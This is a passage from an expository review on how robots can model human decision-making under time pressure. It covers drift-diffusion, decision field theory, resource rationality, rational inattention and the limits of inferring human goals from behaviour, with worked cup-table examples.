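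The best evidence for a real change in risk attitude comes from a larger set of experiments in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017). About 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria chose between a certain amount and a 50% chance of a larger one. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, and others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

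| | Gambled, 7-second limit | Gambled, enforced wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 61% | 67% |
| Losses | 53% | 46% |

The hurried group was more cautious about gains and took more risks over losses, which is closer to the pattern in prospect theory. Their choices were also noisier, with estimates of β about 30% lower for gains and 22% lower for losses. But the groups still differed in risk attitude after Kirchler and colleagues allowed for the noise.

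Their fourth experiment also included a group with no time rule. That group gambled on losses 45% of the time, the same as the hurried group, while the people who had to wait gambled 40% of the time. So for losses, the enforced wait seems to have changed people's attitude to risk, and the deadline did not. For gains, the hurried and waiting groups in this experiment did not differ. A robot's designer might therefore worry as much about a slow arm that keeps people waiting as about a fast one that hurries them.

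The experiments give good evidence that deadlines of a few seconds lower β, and much weaker evidence that they change how people feel about risk. The results are harder to interpret because people who miss the deadline drop out of the data. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2019) reports that people differ a good deal in how well they cope with time limits, so the answers that arrive in time come from a selected group. A robot cannot discard missed answers as an experimenter can, because it still has to work with a partner who has not yet decided.

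### Simpler strategies

A simpler rule is not necessarily worse when time is short. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, tested this by computer simulation. They broke ten strategies into elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and ran each strategy on thousands of random problems with limits of 50, 100 or 150 steps. When a strategy ran out of steps, the program chose the best option found so far or picked at random among those not yet eliminated.

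The most thorough strategy was weighted adding. It multiplies each option's score on every attribute by that attribute's importance, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Elimination by aspects is quicker. It starts with the most important attribute, discards every option that scores below a cutoff, and repeats this with the next most important attribute until one option is left.

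Payne and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where random choice scores 0 and weighted adding with no limit on steps scores 1. Under a 50-step limit, weighted adding scored only 0.2 in the hardest type of problem. Elimination by aspects averaged 0.56, down from 0.69 without the limit, and was the most accurate strategy in three of the four types of problem. It does better because it takes at least a rough look at every option before time runs out, while weighted adding may never reach the last ones.

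They then recorded what people looked up while making similar choices, and found that people adapted to time pressure much as the simulation suggested. People adapt less well when their goals conflict. In *When time is money*, where every moment of delay reduced the payoff, people who aimed for accuracy ended up with less than people who aimed to save effort.

Lowering β cannot account for a person who switches strategies. Suppose a cup's stability counts for 60% of its value to the tower and ease of reach for 40%. The left cup scores 6 for stability and 9 for reach, and the right cup scores 7 and 2. By weighted adding, the left cup is worth 7.2 and the right one 5.0. A hurried person who compares only stability will take the right cup every time. Lowering β in a noisily rational model raises the probability of the right cup, but never above 50%.

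### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

People usually make more errors when they decide faster, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide.

For a choice between two options, the process works as follows. The person keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. If it reaches +a, they choose the first option, and if it reaches −a, they choose the second. At each moment the total moves by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random amount:

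change in evidence = v × dt + s × dW

Here v is the drift, positive if the first option is better, and s is the size of the noise. The term dt is a short stretch of time, and dW is a random step whose variance is equal to dt. Noise can carry the total to the wrong threshold, and the closer the thresholds are, the more often that happens. The model gives both the accuracy and the average time:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va / s²))

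mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va / s²)

With v and s both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the results are:

| Threshold a | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

Someone who lowers their threshold from 1 to 0.5 decides more than three times as fast, but their error rate rises from 12% to 27%. Measured response times are longer than these decision times because people also need time to see the options and move.

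The model connects directly to the human models that robots use. Suppose the drift is proportional to the difference in value between the two options, so that v = c × difference. The first formula then becomes

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2ca / s²) × difference))

This is the noisily rational model for two options, with β equal to 2ca/s². Because β is proportional to the threshold, a person who halves their threshold to save time also halves their β.

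A robot that keeps a fixed β will therefore be wrong whenever the time available varies. If β is 0.1 per point when a person is relaxed, the model predicts an 88% chance that they choose the better of two options 20 points apart. If hurry halves β, the correct figure is 73%. A wrong β also affects what the robot infers about goals. Suppose the two towers call for reaches in opposite directions and the arm starts with even odds. A single reach should raise the probability of the matching tower to 88% if the partner is relaxed, but only to 73% if the partner is hurried.

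In this version, the person decides when to stop. In other tasks, a deadline ends the decision. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) calls the first case free response and the second interrogation. Under interrogation, the person picks whichever option the evidence favours when time runs out. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses the interrogation version to model a human operator who works with robots. At time T, the total evidence has a normal distribution with mean vT and variance s²T, so accuracy is Φ(v√T / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio v√T / s, which determines how consistently the person chooses correctly, doubles when the time quadruples. With v and s at 1, accuracy is 69% at time 0.25, 84% at time 1 and 98% at time 4.

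Some direct evidence supports the idea that drift depends on the difference in value. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) presents a computer model that scores different ways of carrying out manipulation tasks. In one experiment, the difference between two options' scores correlated at −0.59 with the time people took to judge them, so people tended to answer faster when one option was clearly stronger. Nobody was under time pressure, so the experiment tests the drift but not the threshold.

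Dror, Busemeyer and Basola (1999) predicted that if hurried people lower their decision threshold, they would gamble more when the risk of losing is high and less when it is low, because the percentage of gambles taken moves towards 50% in both cases. According to Olschewski and Rieskamp, the data did point to a lower threshold, but Dror and colleagues had not tested whether a change in risk attitude would explain the data as well.

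### Decision field theory

In 1993 the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed decision field theory, which explains the drift that the drift-diffusion model takes as given. In this theory, a person's attention moves from one possible outcome to another, and at each moment they compare the options on the outcome they are considering. These comparisons add up to a preference, which grows until it reaches a threshold.

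Take the earlier choice between the stable tower's certain 100 points and the fast tower's 80% chance of 130. The fast tower is ahead by 30 points when the person imagines it standing and behind by 100 when they imagine it falling. If they imagine it falling 20% of the time, the average comparison is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100, or +4, which favours the fast tower. But each single comparison is either +30 or −100, so the preference swings widely while drifting very slowly towards the fast tower. If the person imagines the fall more than about 23% of the time, the drift turns negative and they come to prefer the stable tower. Under time pressure, a small shift of attention towards losses could therefore change the choice even if the person values the points just as much as before.

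The theory also allows the preference to start away from zero. Someone who has built the stable tower all morning may begin each choice leaning towards it. If the starting point is z, the probability of choosing the better option is

P(better option) = (1 − exp(−2v(z + a) / s²)) / (1 − exp(−4va / s²))

With v and s at 1, and a lean of 0.3 towards the worse option, the results are:

| Threshold a | Neutral start | Start at −0.3 |
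|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |

Most people with this habit overcome it and choose the better option when they have time, but most follow it when they are in a hurry. Lowering β cannot reproduce this reversal, which matters in practice for a robot because time pressure can turn a harmless habit into a systematic error.

Mbagna Nanko's master's thesis, *Decision Field Theory for Human-Multi-robot Collaboration* (2025), uses machine learning to estimate the theory's parameters so that robots can follow a person's changing preferences and attitude to risk, with warehouse work as one application. The drawback is the number of parameters, since the robot has to estimate the threshold, the starting point and the pattern of attention from one partner's choices and response times alone.

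### Advice from a machine

People can also anchor on a machine's suggestion, which means staying too close to an answer they have already seen. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency in 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a course. For each student, the workers saw ten facts and a prediction from an AI system that the experimenters had told them was 85% accurate. The experimenters reversed a correct prediction in 8 of the 36 test cases.

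Each case lasted exactly 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. The workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, where about three quarters of the predictions were right, they disagreed about 10% of the time whatever the limit.

Random error alone does not fit these results, even though 48% is close to chance. If people had been guessing in the 10-second cases, they would also have disagreed more often with the unaltered predictions. A starting point that leans towards the AI system's answer fits better. By the formula above, someone who starts 0.3 towards wrong advice rejects it 77% of the time with a threshold of 1 and 38% with a threshold of 0.5. If the advice is right, they reject it 6% and 8% of the time, respectively. Rastogi and colleagues used a different model, which raises the weight of the prediction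 in Bayes' rule, so this calculation shows only that the drift-diffusion model can produce the same pattern.

The workers could not move on before the time was up, so they also had to wait in the 25-second cases. Kirchler and colleagues' findings on waiting suggest that people who were free to answer early might have used the extra time less well.

Extra time helps most when the advice is wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues based a rule for dividing limited time on this. People get as long as possible for predictions in which the AI system has low confidence, and as little as possible for the rest. The rule is optimal if more time improves the team's accuracy only in the low-confidence cases. In a second experiment, with time limits of 25 and 10 seconds, the rule helped people reject wrong low-confidence predictions when they also saw the system's confidence. But overall performance was about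 the same as with simpler ways of dividing the time. A robot arm that starts towards one cup before its partner has decided may anchor the partner in a similar way, though these experiments tested only advice on a screen.

A machine can also control the time pressure. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, Xu and Zhang (2025) trained a program to decide when to show people a filling progress bar while they did mental arithmetic. Since training on real people would have taken too long, the program practised on a simulated user that included a drift-diffusion model. In a test with 80 people, those who saw the bar when the program chose performed better than those who saw it at random times. In the simulated user, however, the bar affected only response times, and a separate model supplied the accuracy, so the program could not learn how far people trade accuracy for speed.

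### What a pause tells a partner

People also use time as information about each other. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studies this with a version of the card game The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play all of them in ascending order, without turns, talking or signals. Each player can judge the other's hand only from the cards already played and how long the other has waited. The study paired 150 people with programmed partners, so the experimenters knew exactly how each partner decided.

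One kind of program waited half a second for every number between the last card played and its own lowest card, so with a 40 at the start of a round, it would play after 20 seconds. Another kind used its partner's silence to estimate whether the partner's card was higher than its own. If it held a 40 and its partner had only one card, it would start with a 61% probability that the partner's card was higher. That probability would rise as the silence continued, because a partner with a low card would probably have played it early. The program would play once the probability reached 85%, after about 13 seconds with the study's settings.

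This second, Bayesian strategy best described how people played. People also adjusted to their particular partner during a game. The best AI models that Yang and colleagues tested matched or beat people's success rate, and the Bayesian strategy best described these models' play too. But none of the models adapted efficiently to its partner. The game isolates timing well because it removes every other signal. At a cup table, people can also see where their partner is looking and reaching, so they may rely less on silence.

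People who read silence in this way will probably read a robot's pauses too. If a robot arm stops for two seconds to compute its next move, its partner may assume the robot does not want the nearest cup and take the cup. A robot can also learn from a person's pauses, since in the drift-diffusion model a slow choice suggests that the person values the options about equally. But a careful person with a high threshold is also slow, so the robot needs to know a partner's usual pace before it can interpret a hesitation.

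### Hurry in physical work

In almost all of these experiments, people answered by pressing a button. People working with a robot at a table also have to move, and movement has its own speed–accuracy trade-off. *Planning Human-Robot Co-manipulation with Human Motor Control Objectives and Multi-component Reaching Strategies* (2024) describes how people reach for a distant target with a fast, rough movement followed by a slower, more precise one. It models each part with a separate trade-off and uses this model to plan movements that a person and a robot make together.

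Time pressure can therefore affect a reach twice, once when the person chooses a cup and again when they aim for it. If a hurried person's hand heads between two cups, the robot cannot easily tell whether they are still deciding or aiming poorly. People can also start moving before they have decided and change direction on the way, which a button press does not allow.

The deadlines in these experiments lasted between 2 and 32 seconds and usually applied to one isolated choice. On an assembly line, the pressure continues for hours, and time lost on one step leaves less for the next. Few studies vary time pressure while people do physical work with a robot, so designers mostly have to use button-press experiments to estimate how far β falls in a hurried partner.

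## Theories that explain errors by limited mental resources

Laboratory experiments show which way people tend to err. People are less consistent under a deadline, misjudge rare outcomes and can fall back on habit when time is short. But the size of each error depends on the task, and a robot's designer can't run an experiment for every task the robot might do. A theory that derived the errors from their cause would let the designer predict them in new situations.

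Resource rationality, also known as computational rationality, is the theory that people make the best use of limited mental resources and that many of their errors result from saving time and effort. Ho and Griffiths recommend it to roboticists because it could combine accuracy with generality. Expected utility theory applies to any situation but often predicts people's choices badly. A list of known biases predicts choices better in the situations where psychologists found those biases, but it is hard to tell which bias will dominate in a new situation.

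### From goals and costs to behaviour

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out how to build such a model. The researcher begins with the problem that the person has to solve and the environment they are used to. Next comes a list of the mental operations the person could use, such as recalling an outcome or comparing two numbers, with a cost for each. The researcher then looks for the strategy, among all those that these operations allow, with the highest value of

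expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and effort used

The researcher uses this strategy to predict choices and often response times, then compares the predictions with the behavior of real people. If they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem, the operations or the resources each operation uses, and derives the strategy again.

Choosing a cup uses attention, and the main drawback is that the person cannot use that attention for choosing the next cup or watching the robot arm.

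Finding the best strategy can be much harder than making the original decision, but Lieder and Griffiths argue that people do not have to find it each time, because they have mostly acquired it through evolution, childhood development and experience. A person may reach for the nearest cup simply because that rule has worked well before. People's strategies therefore suit the environments in which they developed. Few people have worked beside a robot arm for long, so a new partner may bring habits that suit a human co-worker.

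### Softmax as the result of a cost on information

The noisily rational model was introduced to allow for mistakes, which the earlier theory ruled out, and β was just a parameter fitted to data. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a more general version of the formula from the assumption that thinking takes resources.

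Ortega and Braun treat a decision as a move away from habit. Without thinking, the person would take each action a with probability h(a). Thinking changes these probabilities to q(a), which uses mental resources. They assume that the amount needed to make an event certain depends only on the event's probability, that less probable events need more, and that the amounts for successive steps add up. Only a logarithm fits all three assumptions, so making an event of probability p certain takes −(1/β) × log p. A 25% event takes twice as much as a 50% event, because its probability must double twice to reach certainty instead of once.

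The person then chooses the probabilities q that maximise

[sum of q(a) × V(a)] − (1/β) × [sum of q(a) × log(q(a) / h(a))]

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the divergence of the new probabilities from the habit, which is zero if the person follows the habit.

To find the maximum, consider moving a little probability from one action to another. Raising q(a) slightly changes the total, per unit of probability, by

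V(a) − (1/β) × (log(q(a) / h(a)) + 1)

At the maximum this must be equal for all actions, or the person could gain by shifting probability towards the action where it is higher. So log(q(a) / h(a)) must equal β × V(a) plus a constant, and therefore

q(a) = h(a) × exp(β × V(a)) / [sum of h(b) × exp(β × V(b)) over all available actions b]

If the habit favours no action, h cancels out and the formula becomes the noisily rational model. In this derivation, 1/β is the amount of value subtracted for each unit of information the person processes. When this amount is very small, the person almost always takes the best action. When it is so large that β is close to zero, the person follows the habit, and chooses at random only if the habit favours no action.

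Suppose a partner at the cup table has built the stable tower nine times out of ten. The scoring then changes, and the fast tower becomes worth 20 points more on average. The formula predicts how often the partner will still build the stable one:

| β (per point) | Stable tower, no habit | Stable tower, 90% habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 14% |

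With β at 0.1, the person is more likely to choose the worse option, which the noisily rational model can never predict. Always building the fast tower would gain 20 points over always building the stable one, but overriding the habit completely would carry a penalty of 10 × log(10), or about 23 points. Following the habit gains 2 points with no penalty. The 55–45 mix gains 9.0 points with a penalty of 4.1, which is the largest net gain of any mix.

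Time pressure makes this error more common. If a deadline halves β from 0.2 to 0.1, the partner goes from usually building the better tower to usually building the worse one. The drift-diffusion model with a biased starting point predicts a similar reversal.

The habit term also helps in the example of the person reaching around a bowl, where adding a second, nearly identical leftward movement wrongly raised the predicted chance of going left. If the two leftward movements split the original one's 50% habit probability equally, with 25% each, the predicted chance of going left stays at 50%.

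The Allais pair is harder to explain. Like the noisily rational model, this formula predicts the same split in both choices, unless people habitually choose the certain option. They may do so, but researchers would have to measure that habit separately before it counted as an explanation.

### Paying attention only when it is worthwhile

Economists reached a similar formula by studying attention. Christopher Sims introduced the theory of rational inattention in 2003. It holds that people have limited attention for taking in even freely available information, so they direct it where it is most useful. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of consumers who do not cut their spending as their bank balance falls, although they could check it at any time. Similarly, a person may not notice that a robot arm has slowed down, even when the arm is in plain view.

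Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that a rationally inattentive person chooses in proportion to h(a) × exp(β × V(a)). In their version, h(a) is the average probability of choosing a across all the situations the person expects to meet. This average is part of the person's best plan for paying attention, so a modeller who knows what the person expects can calculate it.

Lieder and Griffiths point out the surprising consequence that adding an option can make people more likely to choose one that was already there. Suppose the table is equally likely to be level or slightly tilted, and checking takes effort worth 2 points. The left cup is worth 5 points either way. The right cup is worth 8 on a level table and nothing on a tilted one, so it is worth 4 on average. Checking and then taking the better cup would earn 6.5 points on average, or 4.5 after subtracting the effort. With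 only these two cups, the person therefore does better by taking the left one without checking.

Adding a wedge-shaped cup that earns 20 points on a tilted table and loses 20 on a level one makes checking well worth the effort. Whenever the table turns out to be level, the person takes the right cup, which they never took before. In the noisily rational model, by contrast, an extra option can only lower the probability of the others if the values and β stay fixed. A robot that offers its partner a new tool could therefore make the partner use the old ones more or less often.

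### How long to think

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, describe a driver on the way to give a presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead, just before the last exit for several miles. The driver has a few seconds to decide whether to leave the motorway, and must also decide how much to think, how far ahead to plan and whether to stop rehearsing the talk.

In their account, the driver should stop thinking when more thought is likely to gain fewer points than the delay would lose. Suppose the first second of thought improves the expected result by 5 points, the next by 2.5 and the one after that by 1.25. If each second of delay subtracts 2 points, the driver should stop after two seconds, and if it subtracts 3, after one. Real decisions are harder because people have to estimate how much further thought will help.

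A person can approach an uncertain choice by imagining how it might turn out. Suppose they think the left cup has a 70% chance of being the one the tower needs, and the right cup 30%. If they imagine one outcome and follow it, they take the left cup 70% of the time and are right 58% of the time. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority raises this to only 61%. If imagining each outcome takes one second and placing a cup takes three, a person who imagines one outcome makes a correct choice about every 7 seconds, compared with every 10 for a person who imagines three.

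Lieder and Griffiths cite a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues showing that deciding after a single imagined outcome is best as long as the action takes no more than three times as long as imagining it. When the stakes are higher, more thought is worthwhile. This is broadly consistent with experiments in which people choose the better option more consistently as the payment for a correct choice rises. The theory also predicts that people think more before a slow action, such as placing a cup carefully, than before pressing a button.

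A person who can imagine only a few outcomes should include the ones that matter most, such as a tower collapsing. Ho and Griffiths explain that focusing on extreme events makes estimates from small samples less variable but also biases them. This could be why people overweight rare outcomes when they read the odds, but not when they learn from experience and may never have seen those outcomes.

### Planning several steps ahead

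A person choosing among three cups at each step has 9 ways to take the next two steps and 59,049 ways to take the next ten, which is too many for anyone to consider. A robot could assume that its human partner always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, such as two. In resource rationality, however, people choose how far ahead to plan. They should look further ahead when a mistake would have serious consequences and less far when time is short.

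Psychologists have made such planning visible by having people choose a spider's route through a web on a screen. Each spot hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. People could click on a spot to see its value, but they had to wait three seconds after every click. When they had seen enough, they moved the spider three steps. The clicks stood for thoughts and the waits for the time that thinking takes, so the experimenters could calculate the best way to plan and compare it with what people did.

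On average, people earned 4.9 points more per round than random clicking would have, and only 0.9 less than the best strategy with the same number of clicks. They also adapted their search to where the large gains and losses were. When these were at the start of each path, people looked at several starts before going deeper. When they were at the end, people tended to follow one path all the way. When they could be anywhere, people continued along a path only if it looked promising. A person who always looked exactly two steps ahead would have done badly when the large values were at the end.

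In a version where people could click anywhere, they departed systematically from the best strategy by preferring to work forwards from the spider, even when that had no advantage. With values spread evenly over the web, 92% of their clicks followed on from a spot they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the best strategy.

A robot could correctly assume that its partner plans well and still predict the wrong next step, because there are often several good ways to plan. In experiments that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of a decision and the time it took, but their individual planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

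Planning gives way to habit with practice. Gershman and colleagues explain that a beginner benefits from thinking through the consequences of each action, while someone with long experience can save effort by reusing actions that have worked. Habits become a drawback when the task changes. Animals with extensive training keep working for a food even after experimenters have made it unpleasant by pairing it with illness, whereas animals with moderate training adjust. A robot should therefore expect its most experienced partner to be the slowest to respond to a new table layout.

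People can also save effort by simplifying the task itself. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) propose that people plan with a simplified picture of the task, whereas the usual account assumes they hold a complete picture and use shortcuts to search through it. In theoretical work cited by Lieder and Griffiths, Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman found that it is often best to ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables.

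People who leave things out of their mental picture of a task make different errors from people who plan only a few steps ahead. Someone with a short planning horizon takes a cup now that they will need later, while someone who has left the robot arm out of their picture may plan ten steps perfectly and still reach into its path. The robot could not predict that collision by changing the horizon in its model of the person, because it would need to know which objects the person is keeping track of. Gaze may provide a clue, since Ho and Griffiths describe a model of choosing between three snacks in which people benefit from looking longest at the most valuable ones, as they do in practice.

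Memory limits can also make sensible behaviour look odd. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulated a forgetful agent that goes back to check an object it has already seen, which is the best choice if it has forgotten what it saw.

### Simple rules and lists of biases

In an older explanation of the same errors, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people use simple rules that work because they fit their environment. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most important feature and moves to the next feature only if they are tied. Suppose a cup scores 4 points if it is stable, 2 if it is within reach and 1 if it is dry. Stability outweighs the other two features together, so take-the-best always picks the cup with the higher total. If the scores were 4, 3 and 2, it would sometimes pick the worse cup, because the other two features together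 would outweigh stability.

Using less information can improve a decision. A person who has seen only a few towers cannot reliably estimate the importance of ten features, and a rule that uses only the best one avoids the resulting errors. In this tradition, a simple rule may therefore be better than a complex one even for someone with unlimited time. Resource rationality can lead to the same rule, but it also predicts when a person will switch to another because time is less scarce or the stakes are higher.

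The other tradition, which began with Tversky and Kahneman in the 1970s, documents biases and attributes them to fast but fallible mental shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths object that psychologists have proposed so many shortcuts that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Prospect theory came out of this tradition and makes numerical predictions, but Lieder and Griffiths note that it describes the biases without explaining their causes.

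The three approaches differ in how they model the partner who has built the stable tower nine times out of ten. The fast tower is now worth 20 points more. A robot that relies on a list of biases would predict the stable tower, because people tend to stay with what they know. It could not predict from the list alone whether a lead of 200 points would change the partner's choice.

With the heuristics approach, the robot has to work out which rule the partner follows. A partner who repeats whatever worked last time will keep building the stable tower until it fails, however far ahead the other tower's average score is, while a partner who compares average scores will switch at once.

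A resource-rational model with β at 0.1 predicts that a person will choose the stable tower 55% of the time. This probability falls to 31% if the lead grows to 30 points and rises to 77% if time pressure halves β. A gradual change in one person's choices as the lead grows would therefore favour resource rationality over a single fixed rule. The same change across a group would not, because people who switch rules at different points would also produce it.

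### Can a suitable cost explain anything?

The main objection to resource rationality is that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing what to treat as effortful or harmful. If people ignore a cup, the researcher can assume that attention takes a lot of effort, and if they stare at it too long, that mistakes have serious consequences. Bates, Sims and Jacobs make a version of this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article. They consider the approach worthwhile but complain that it does not limit what counts as a constraint, so models of different mental abilities often assume constraints that have nothing in common.

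For any β, the formula with the habit term can produce any percentage between 0 and 100 if the habit is chosen to match. For example, a β of 0.1 and a 90% habit predict that the partner builds the stable tower 55% of the time, and so do a β of 0.05 and a 77% habit. Fitting a single percentage is therefore no evidence for the theory.

But the two versions make different predictions in a new situation. If the fast tower's lead grows from 20 to 30 points, the first predicts that the person will choose the stable tower 31% of the time, and the second predicts 43%. Defenders of the approach therefore reply that researchers should measure costs independently, or estimate them in one task and use the same values in another. Lieder and Griffiths also present resource rationality as a method for finding good models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

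Fleig-Goldstein's *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (2026) treats failed predictions as one of the method's strengths, because a systematic gap between optimal behaviour and what people do can reveal an unknown limit. Fleig-Goldstein's *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (2026) gives a formal argument for starting with the optimal model and adding limits as the data require. This is a good reason to work in that order, but each new limit must still be tested on data other than the data that suggested it.

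The spider experiments partly meet this standard. The experimenters set the waiting time themselves, but they estimated how much each person minded it from that person's own clicks. They discovered one limit, the preference for planning forwards, in the data and then tested it in a new task, in which people planned a road trip and looked up hotel prices city by city. The optimal model predicted people's searches best when it included the forward preference. Without that preference, it did worse than a simple rule of checking the nearest cities first. The experiments carried the form of the model over to a new task, but not the estimates for a particular person.

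A stronger success came from a computer program that searched for the best strategy for choosing between gambles. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, it found a rule that psychologists had not described, in which a person looks only at what each gamble pays in the likely case and takes the first one that pays enough. According to Lieder and Griffiths, a follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this rule in just those conditions. Because the prediction came before the data, nobody could have adjusted the assumptions about how much effort thinking takes to fit the results.

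The theory predicts behaviour less well when the experiment sets the penalty for deliberating. In some tasks, people judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving and try to maximise their points per second. The only penalty for deliberating is lost time, so researchers can calculate the best threshold in the drift-diffusion model without fitting anything. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than this threshold requires before they decide. A defender of the theory could add a penalty for mistakes, but would then have to show that the same penalty predicts behaviour in another task.

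Ortega and Braun's formula is a mathematical derivation and does not provide a measured value of β for any person. A robot could test the formula at the cup table by estimating its partner's habit and β from towers built under several scoring systems, then keeping both fixed to predict what the partner does under a new one. If the designer had to refit both after every change in scoring, a simple record of the partner's past choices would be just as useful to the robot.

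## What behaviour can reveal about goals and errors

A robot can distinguish a partner with a strong habit and a high β from one with a weaker habit and a lower β by changing the scoring. But two explanations of a person's behaviour can predict the same choices in every possible situation and still attribute completely different goals to that person.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that different combinations of goals and errors can always explain the same behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's wants into actions and includes any biases. The planner might pick the best option every time, follow the noisily rational model, or look only two steps ahead. The robot observes only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the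 planner from it.

### Three explanations of the same actions

Suppose a partner builds the fast tower whenever the robot arm is resting and the stable tower whenever it is moving. Here are three explanations, with the points that each tower is worth to the person:

| Explanation | Fast, arm resting | Stable, arm resting | Fast, arm moving | Stable, arm moving | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
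| Rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest score |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fixed rule, whatever the score |

All three predict the same tower every time. But if the arm had to build a tower for this person by itself, it should build the stable one if the person is rational, the fast one if the person is anti-rational, and either one if the person is acting from habit.

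The same trick works for any behaviour. A reward function that gives one point to whatever the person does in each situation, and none to anything else, makes the person look perfectly rational. Reversing its signs makes them look perfectly anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem goes further and shows that, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can output that policy whatever the reward function is.

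The theorem assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. It also implies that, whatever the robot does to help, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the robot's regret (how far the result falls short of the best one) at least half of the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example than a person who always chooses what they want least. Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think Bob probably lacks the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his confidence shows he probably has them. Calling makes sense in either case, even though the two goals are exact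 opposites.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward function. They show that the explanations in the table are always among the simplest.

Applying the planner to the reward function in the shortest explanation that fits the person's behaviour gives the person's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so the program for each is at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the correct explanation always has an opposite of nearly the same length.

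The argument holds only if the programming language can express these operations briefly. Ordinary languages can, but someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Even if a program's running time is counted along with its length, simplicity is not enough to identify the correct explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct explanation is more complex than the wrong ones, because a realistic planner has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais choices in 1974, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed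 their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A robot needs such assumptions too, and it cannot get them from observation alone. At the cup table, assuming that people prefer higher scores would rule out the anti-rational explanation.

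### When the human model is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be a little wrong, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in that assumption leads to only a small error in the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. In both, the robot picks the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the gap between the assumed and true models as a divergence, which is zero when both models give the same probabilities.

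Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, such as where along a table edge someone puts a cup. For any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose true goal is very far from the one the robot infers.

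For example, with positions along the edge numbered from 0 to 1, a person might want the cup near 0 but also be oddly drawn to one very narrow strip at 1. The person's behaviour as a whole would hardly differ from the model, because the strip is so small. But if the robot has recorded only one action, and it falls in the strip, the robot will infer that the goal is near 1. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the odd attraction would have to be exactly where the recorded actions are.

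The encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

It requires the data to single out one best-fitting reward function. It also requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward's parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. As the parameters change in one direction, the action's probability can then rise and later fall, but it can't rise again.

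With plenty of data, the assumed model at the true reward fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the divergence. No reward can make it fit better than a perfect model, so moving from the true reward to the inferred one improves the fit by at most the divergence. Because the curve bends by at least c, the fit at a distance d from the best-fitting reward is worse by at least (c / 2) × d². The squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

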